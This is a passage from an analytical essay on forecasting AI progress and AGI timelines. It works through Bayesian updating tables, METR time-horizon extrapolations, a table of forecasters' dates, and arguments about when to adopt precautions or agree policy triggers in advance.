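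- Over what stretch of time is it reasonable to predict technology?
- Do innovations appear faster than the bottlenecks that hold progress back?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years about how long exponential growth can last. Kurzweil sees an endless series of S-curves that add up to exponential growth, while Modis sees one large S-curve and thinks humanity has reached the middle of it. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curves level off, which past data can't settle. S-curve forecasts can also set the limit too low. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

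Fisher and Severini are right that these assumptions influence people's forecasts, but they understate how much evidence can help answer the questions. An employer can find out whether AI does a job well without deciding whether it is really intelligent. Forecasting 2028 doesn't require a theory of all human history. At Anthropic, METR tried to measure something close to the balance between innovations and bottlenecks in AI research.

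They also conclude that transformationalists have the heavier burden of argument. Schubert argues that this burden has shifted. Earlier forecasts of AGI relied on disputable analogies with the brain, but by May 2026 forecasters could look directly at trends in what AI could do and what customers paid for it. He thinks the charge of hype is more convincing about share prices than about purchases, since people who use AI every day are unlikely to be badly wrong about its value. So, in his view, anyone who expects very long timelines must explain why revenue growth will slow dramatically.

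One of his commenters, Yarrow Bouchard, replies that the same revenue is compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow AI that is useful but won't lead to AGI soon. She thinks a trend doesn't predict the future unless someone can explain what causes it and why the cause will last. This is a fair objection to treating revenue as proof, but the ratio still isn't exactly 1, because revenue on this scale is more probable if AI will soon do most jobs than if it won't. Much of the argument over who has the burden of proof seems to be about starting odds, which revenue figures can't settle.

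Scientists deal with different starting points by collecting evidence until those starting points no longer matter, which takes time. Cotra compares science with a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged and 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

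Part of the delay arises because people who start out more doubtful need more evidence. Someone who gives a claim a 20% chance needs a combined likelihood ratio of 76 to reach 95%, which four independent findings with a ratio of 3 each would supply. Someone who starts at 1% needs about 1,900, or seven such findings, so a field that waits for its most doubtful members will reach a conclusion later than the members who saw it first.

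Cotra thinks this caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. She still defends the caution because she expects that governments that felt free to act on speculative arguments would more often ban vaccines or adopt other crank policies than regulate AI carefully. Shared standards of proof take longer to meet, but they produce conclusions that people accept whatever they believed at the start. They also protect against bias and conflicts of interest, because it is easier to check whether someone followed a rule than whether they are honest.

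That defence is convincing for most subjects, where a late decision does harm but people can still correct it. It is weaker if AI could do irreversible harm before the evidence is complete. People don't have to reach consensus before taking precautions that make sense at both 20% and 55%, and Kokotajlo and Erdil found some fairly easily.

Cotra also hopes that consensus will form faster on AI than it did on climate change, because each new model gives researchers something to test. Arrhenius had to wait decades for the planet to warm measurably, while AI companies release new models every few months. But findings count fully as separate evidence only if they are independent. Seven successive models built with much the same methods and tested on much the same tasks may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

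## How long will it take to learn the answer?

Each new model adds some evidence, but it won't answer all four questions about LLM progress at the same time. A dramatic answer could arrive in a single week. An undramatic one takes much longer, because people have to keep waiting for something that doesn't happen. These are rough ranges, counted from December 2026:

| Question | Wait for a dramatic answer | Wait for a confident answer if nothing dramatic happens |
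|---|---|---|
| How capable do the systems become? | 1 to 4 years | 8 to 10 years, perhaps longer |
| Do they speed up their own development? | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 5 years |
| How much do they change the economy? | 3 to 7 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Do they behave as people want? | Could come any day, if the answer is bad | No end date |

The ranges for capability come from extrapolated task lengths and from what a run of years without AGI would show.

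Self-acceleration should become clear sooner, because a compounding feedback loop would be visible within a few generations of models. People inside the AI companies will know first. The slowdown in inputs expected around 2028 will also make self-acceleration easier to detect. If capabilities keep growing at the same pace while compute grows more slowly, better algorithms must be making up the difference, and researchers can ask how much of the algorithmic improvement came from AI.

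AI's effect on the economy won't be clear until firms have reorganised and statisticians have confirmed the result, so even a two-point rise in productivity growth would not be confirmed until about 2033. Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He views AI as a normal technology, but he made an exception for a future break such as recursive self-improvement. So even on his view, the effect on the economy depends partly on whether AI comes to accelerate its own development.

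No amount of waiting will settle how AI models will behave. Even ten years without a catastrophe would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a constant risk above 26% a year, and most of that evidence would come from models no longer in use. People will have to decide how far to trust each new model before they know how it will behave.

### When could models do a month's work?

The table extrapolates the time horizon from the 27 hours and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models, and then from three less favourable starting points:

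| Starting point | Doubling time | Wait for a working month (167 hours) | Wait for a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tests, 50% success) | 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| 27 hours (METR's tests, 50% success) | 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| About 5 hours (METR's tests, 80% success) | 3.6 months | 18 months | 31 months |
| 2.2 hours (jobs OpenAI's researchers delegated, 50% success) | 5 months | 31 months | 49 months |

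The first row gives September 2027 for a month's work and autumn 2028 for a year's. The last row gives spring 2029 and late 2030. The 5-hour figure is based on the assumption that the newest models' success rate falls with task length in the same way GPT-5's did. The last row is based on success rates from only two months.

These calculations show when a trend would reach a given level if its slope stayed constant. They are not forecasts, and the slope has already changed. The second row uses roughly the long-run doubling time that ryan_greenblatt gave in August 2025, which makes both waits about twice as long.

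The starting level matters less. An error of a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would move the dates in the first row by only about four months.

The results also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) warned in March that its standard curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. With changes that large, the dates for a month's work in the first and third rows would be about three months apart instead of nine.

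Extrapolation can't make up for the lack of long tasks. The set METR used in March had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length, so the step from a day's work to a month's could be harder or easier than earlier steps. Even a model with a horizon of a month might have poor judgment about which month-long projects are worth doing.

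Even if the first row is right, METR's present method probably won't confirm it in time. Timing two people on each of 50 year-long tasks would take 100 people a year, and at the current rate the horizon would grow tenfold while they worked. The first convincing evidence of a year-long horizon will more likely come from real projects that people give to agents, where success is harder to define.

### Why a no takes longer than a yes

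Suppose there is a 60% chance that present methods are enough to reach AGI, and that if they are, each year brings a 25% chance of success. If AGI arrives, the 60% jumps to 100%. Each year without it lowers the figure, but only gradually, because a quiet year is quite likely even if the methods work. If p is the starting belief and h is the annual chance of success, the belief after n years without success is:

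p(1 − h)^n / (p(1 − h)^n + 1 − p)

The 60% falls to 39% after three years, 26% after five and 13% after eight. It takes about nine years to reach 10%, which is the main reason for the long wait for a confident no on capability. Changing the two inputs gives:

| Starting belief | Annual chance of success | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years | Years to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
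| 60% | 25% | 39% | 26% | 13% | 9 |
| 60% | 50% | 16% | 4% | 1% | 4 |
| 60% | 10% | 52% | 47% | 39% | 25 |
| 30% | 25% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 5 |
| 90% | 25% | 79% | 68% | 47% | 15 |

How long it takes to learn the answer depends more on the annual chance of success a person expects than on their starting belief. Someone who expects success within a year or two will find out fairly soon whether they were wrong. Someone who thinks present methods will work eventually, with a 10% chance each year, could see eight years pass without success and still give those methods a 39% chance of working. Bold forecasts are therefore the easiest to refute, but the failure of one is only weak evidence against the cautious forecasts made alongside it.

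The annual chance will probably fall, because companies can keep increasing their inputs this quickly for only a few more years. If it is 35% for four years and 10% after that, the 60% falls to 21% by the end of 2030 and then takes another four years to fall to 15%. On these assumptions, by about 2030 people will have learned most of what they can learn just by waiting.

People can also learn from signs that come before success or failure. Suppose a good test each year gives a result that is twice as likely if present methods are not enough to reach AGI as if they are. If AGI also hasn't arrived, such results would lower the belief that present methods are enough from 60% to 10% in under three years, instead of nine. Tests of judgment or of learning on the job might be that informative, but another record in mathematics would not be, since both sides now expect one.

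### The dates people give

Forecasts made or still in use in late 2026 run from 2027 to the next century, partly because they refer to different things. On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave one of the earliest dates, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His colleague Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the direction of the AI Futures Project's latest change but thought it went somewhat too far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the LEAP panel's dates.

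| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 65% before 2028 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the thinking tasks that people typically can |
| AI Futures Project | Likely in 2027 | AI could replace a company's whole research staff |
| AI Futures Project | 35 to 65% before 2028 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | AI could replace a company's whole research staff |
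| Demis Hassabis | Late 2028 to late 2029 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Prediction markets, early 2026 | 2030s | AGI, under varying definitions |
| Ege Erdil | Median 2040 | Full automation |
| LEAP panel | Median 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | More than half the panel agrees that AGI exists |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Median 2047 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
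| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Median 2116 | Machines can do every occupation |

The AI Futures Project estimated its dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development. The entry for prediction markets comes from Sarma and colleagues, who wrote before most of this year's results came out, so current market prices could imply earlier dates.

Some of the rows are compatible. Legg and Hassabis could both be right, because an AI that can do what people typically can might arrive a year or two before one with every human ability. Erdil's date could fit with either of theirs if robots and factories take another decade. But the LEAP experts and the AI Futures Project, whose target is at least as demanding as the experts', can hardly both be right.

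According to Lee, the panel's median date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20%, the date by which they think agreement is more likely than not is later than 2050. The forecast is also for when the panel will agree that AGI exists, and AI that met the definition in 2032 might take several more years to persuade half the panel.

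Agreement could come slowly. By the panel's eighth round of questions, in spring 2026, 74% of participants were still within one point of their first forecast on the panel's scale of AI's importance. But some had moved a long way, and the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" had risen from 38% to 53%.

Todd's rule is that when a company leader says six months, it means six to 18 months. By that rule, Hassabis's two to three years might mean two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. This correction is crude, because the rule comes from predictions about the near future and may not hold over several years.

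By the end of 2027, events will have partly tested the first four rows, though a 65% forecast can turn out wrong and still have been reasonable. The last four rows will remain untested for a long time unless AGI comes early. Early forecasts also need a usable definition. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. At the end of 2027, readers could disagree about whether that prediction was right and have no way to settle it.

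Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what physicists knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be extraordinary evidence of original thought, but failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train an LLM today.

### What waiting can gain and lose

Waiting is valuable when people can learn whether they need a precaution before they pay for it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, there is a 30% chance that people will need it, and going without it would then lose them 20 units. If the danger can't arrive within a year, and a year's evidence will settle whether it is real, waiting reduces the average cost from 1 unit to 0.3, because people buy the precaution only if they need it.

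Now suppose that a real danger has a chance q of arriving within the year, before anyone has prepared. The average cost of waiting becomes:

0.3 × (20q + 1 − q)

This exceeds 1 when q is above about 12%. If the loss were only 5 units, waiting would remain the better choice until q reached 58%. So waiting makes sense when people can repair most of the damage afterwards, but much less sense when the loss is very large or permanent.

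The example overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that a year is enough to answer the question. In the earlier calculation, one quiet year lowered the 60% belief only to 53%. Most decision-makers who wait until the end of 2027 will either have seen something dramatic, perhaps too late to prepare for it, or know only slightly more than they do now.

Preparation also takes time. The main measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time, from 27 hours to about five working months. Lawmakers would therefore be writing rules for models much more capable than any they had seen.

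The date when AGI arrives matters less for a decision about precautions than the last date when that decision can still change anything. Mowshowitz lists this "Point of No Return" separately from the dates when AI reaches a given ability, when it affects the physical world and when people no longer take part in AI research. The point of no return could come before any visible disaster. Mowshowitz wants plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. A group that uses up all its money and credibility on a 2027 deadline would have none left if the events came later.

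Theft could remove the option to slow down. Paul Christiano told Patel that companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. His argument holds even if an explosion next year is unlikely, because better security takes time to build and would also be useful if progress were slow.

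### The case against acting on weak forecasts

Sarma and colleagues object to the common claim that preparing too little is always worse than preparing too much, because the same arithmetic could justify almost any precaution if the assumed loss were large enough. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions nobody tried to make.

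The forecasts are also weak. Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates for AGI among the least robust signals. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. The five-year record of underestimating language models is a reason to take early dates more seriously than that analysis suggests, but it doesn't justify reorganising a country around one of them.

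Forecasts can also change what they predict. A widely believed forecast of early AGI can attract money and researchers, which brings AGI closer, or it can frighten governments into slowing development. A slowdown would make the forecast almost impossible to judge. If a pause begins in early 2027 and no AI can replace a research staff by December, supporters of the AI Futures Project will say that the pause worked, and critics will say that AI would not have reached that point anyway.

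These objections are strongest against measures that are expensive, hard to reverse and useful only if AGI comes soon. They are weaker against hiring people who can test advanced models, or securing the models' weights, which would be worth doing whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. A long pause in development is harder to judge, because it would sacrifice a lot if the danger were remote, but waiting for proof could make the pause useless if the danger were close.

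### Triggers agreed in advance

Sarma and colleagues propose a middle course in which governments and companies prepare plans now and agree on observable events that would make them reconsider. Their two examples are AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Agreeing beforehand makes it harder to explain away an uncomfortable result, and having a plan ready saves time.

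The date of the first trigger depends on how people measure it. If "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, METR's trend would reach that length at 50% success around May 2027, while the trend in OpenAI's delegated jobs would reach it at the end of 2028. A useful trigger therefore has to specify the kind of work, the success rate and who judges the result.

The second trigger may already have been reached in name. By Anthropic's internal measure, which Lee cites, Claude led under 1% of the company's model research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) kept growing at that rate, the share passed half in October. But given METR's doubts that month about what AI can contribute alone, Claude may lead many routine tasks while people still do the work that determines the pace of research.

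This supports Sarma and colleagues' warning against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once a model crosses them. But if a trigger only requires people to reconsider, they can reconsider and do nothing. One compromise would be to make the first response automatic but modest, such as an outside assessment within a month, and to leave larger decisions to people who have seen the results.

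Different decisions also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues propose planning security measures for the shorter of the plausible timelines and triggering them when a dangerous ability first exists, before any product contains it. Support for workers could wait until jobs and wages change, but governments would have to set aside money and expand retraining programmes years earlier. Economic evidence from the 2030s can still guide a labour ministry, but a security agency that waited for it would act several years after the danger began.

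### Ways to shorten the wait

**Release of company data.** Outsiders could learn most quickly about self-acceleration, because much of the evidence already exists, including what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Sarma and colleagues see a collective-action problem, in which competition, reputation and possible regulation make every company unwilling to publish first. They suggest that companies adopt a common format now, so that they can share figures quickly if coordination becomes necessary. They also think that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s. At the present rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, but only about 1.8-fold in a quarter.

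**Longer and less checkable tests.** Evaluators need to start timing people on month-long tasks before models can complete them. They could begin now with a few long projects in several fields, and pay experts to judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work. The judging would be expensive and the experts would sometimes disagree, but the results would address the sceptics' most important remaining claim. Regular repeats of METR's uplift pilot would also help address it.

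Two other predictions for 2027 in the *State of AI Report* would make good tests. One is that after a month of real work, agents will halve their failure rate on new tasks without a change of model, which is close to a definition of learning on the job. The other is that an autonomous team of AIs will beat human-led model research, given the same time and compute. Lee considers both hard to grade, because companies measure failure differently and nobody has said who decides which team won. The *State of AI Report* could fix this by choosing the measure and the judges before the results come in.

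**Predictions registered in advance** are useful even when they fail, if they set clear thresholds. The previous *State of AI Report* predicted that AI agents would make 5% of large retailers' online sales. Agents did buy things in 2026, but far less than that, so the report counted the prediction as wrong. Without the threshold, it would probably have counted it as partly right. Overall, it counted two of its ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

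Conditional predictions would help even more, because people often disagree about what a result means after they have seen it. In a pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025), eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, given each of several hypothetical test results. In a larger version, Kokotajlo, Erdil and members of the LEAP panel could say what they would expect in 2029 if models could do month-long projects by the end of 2027, and if models couldn't.
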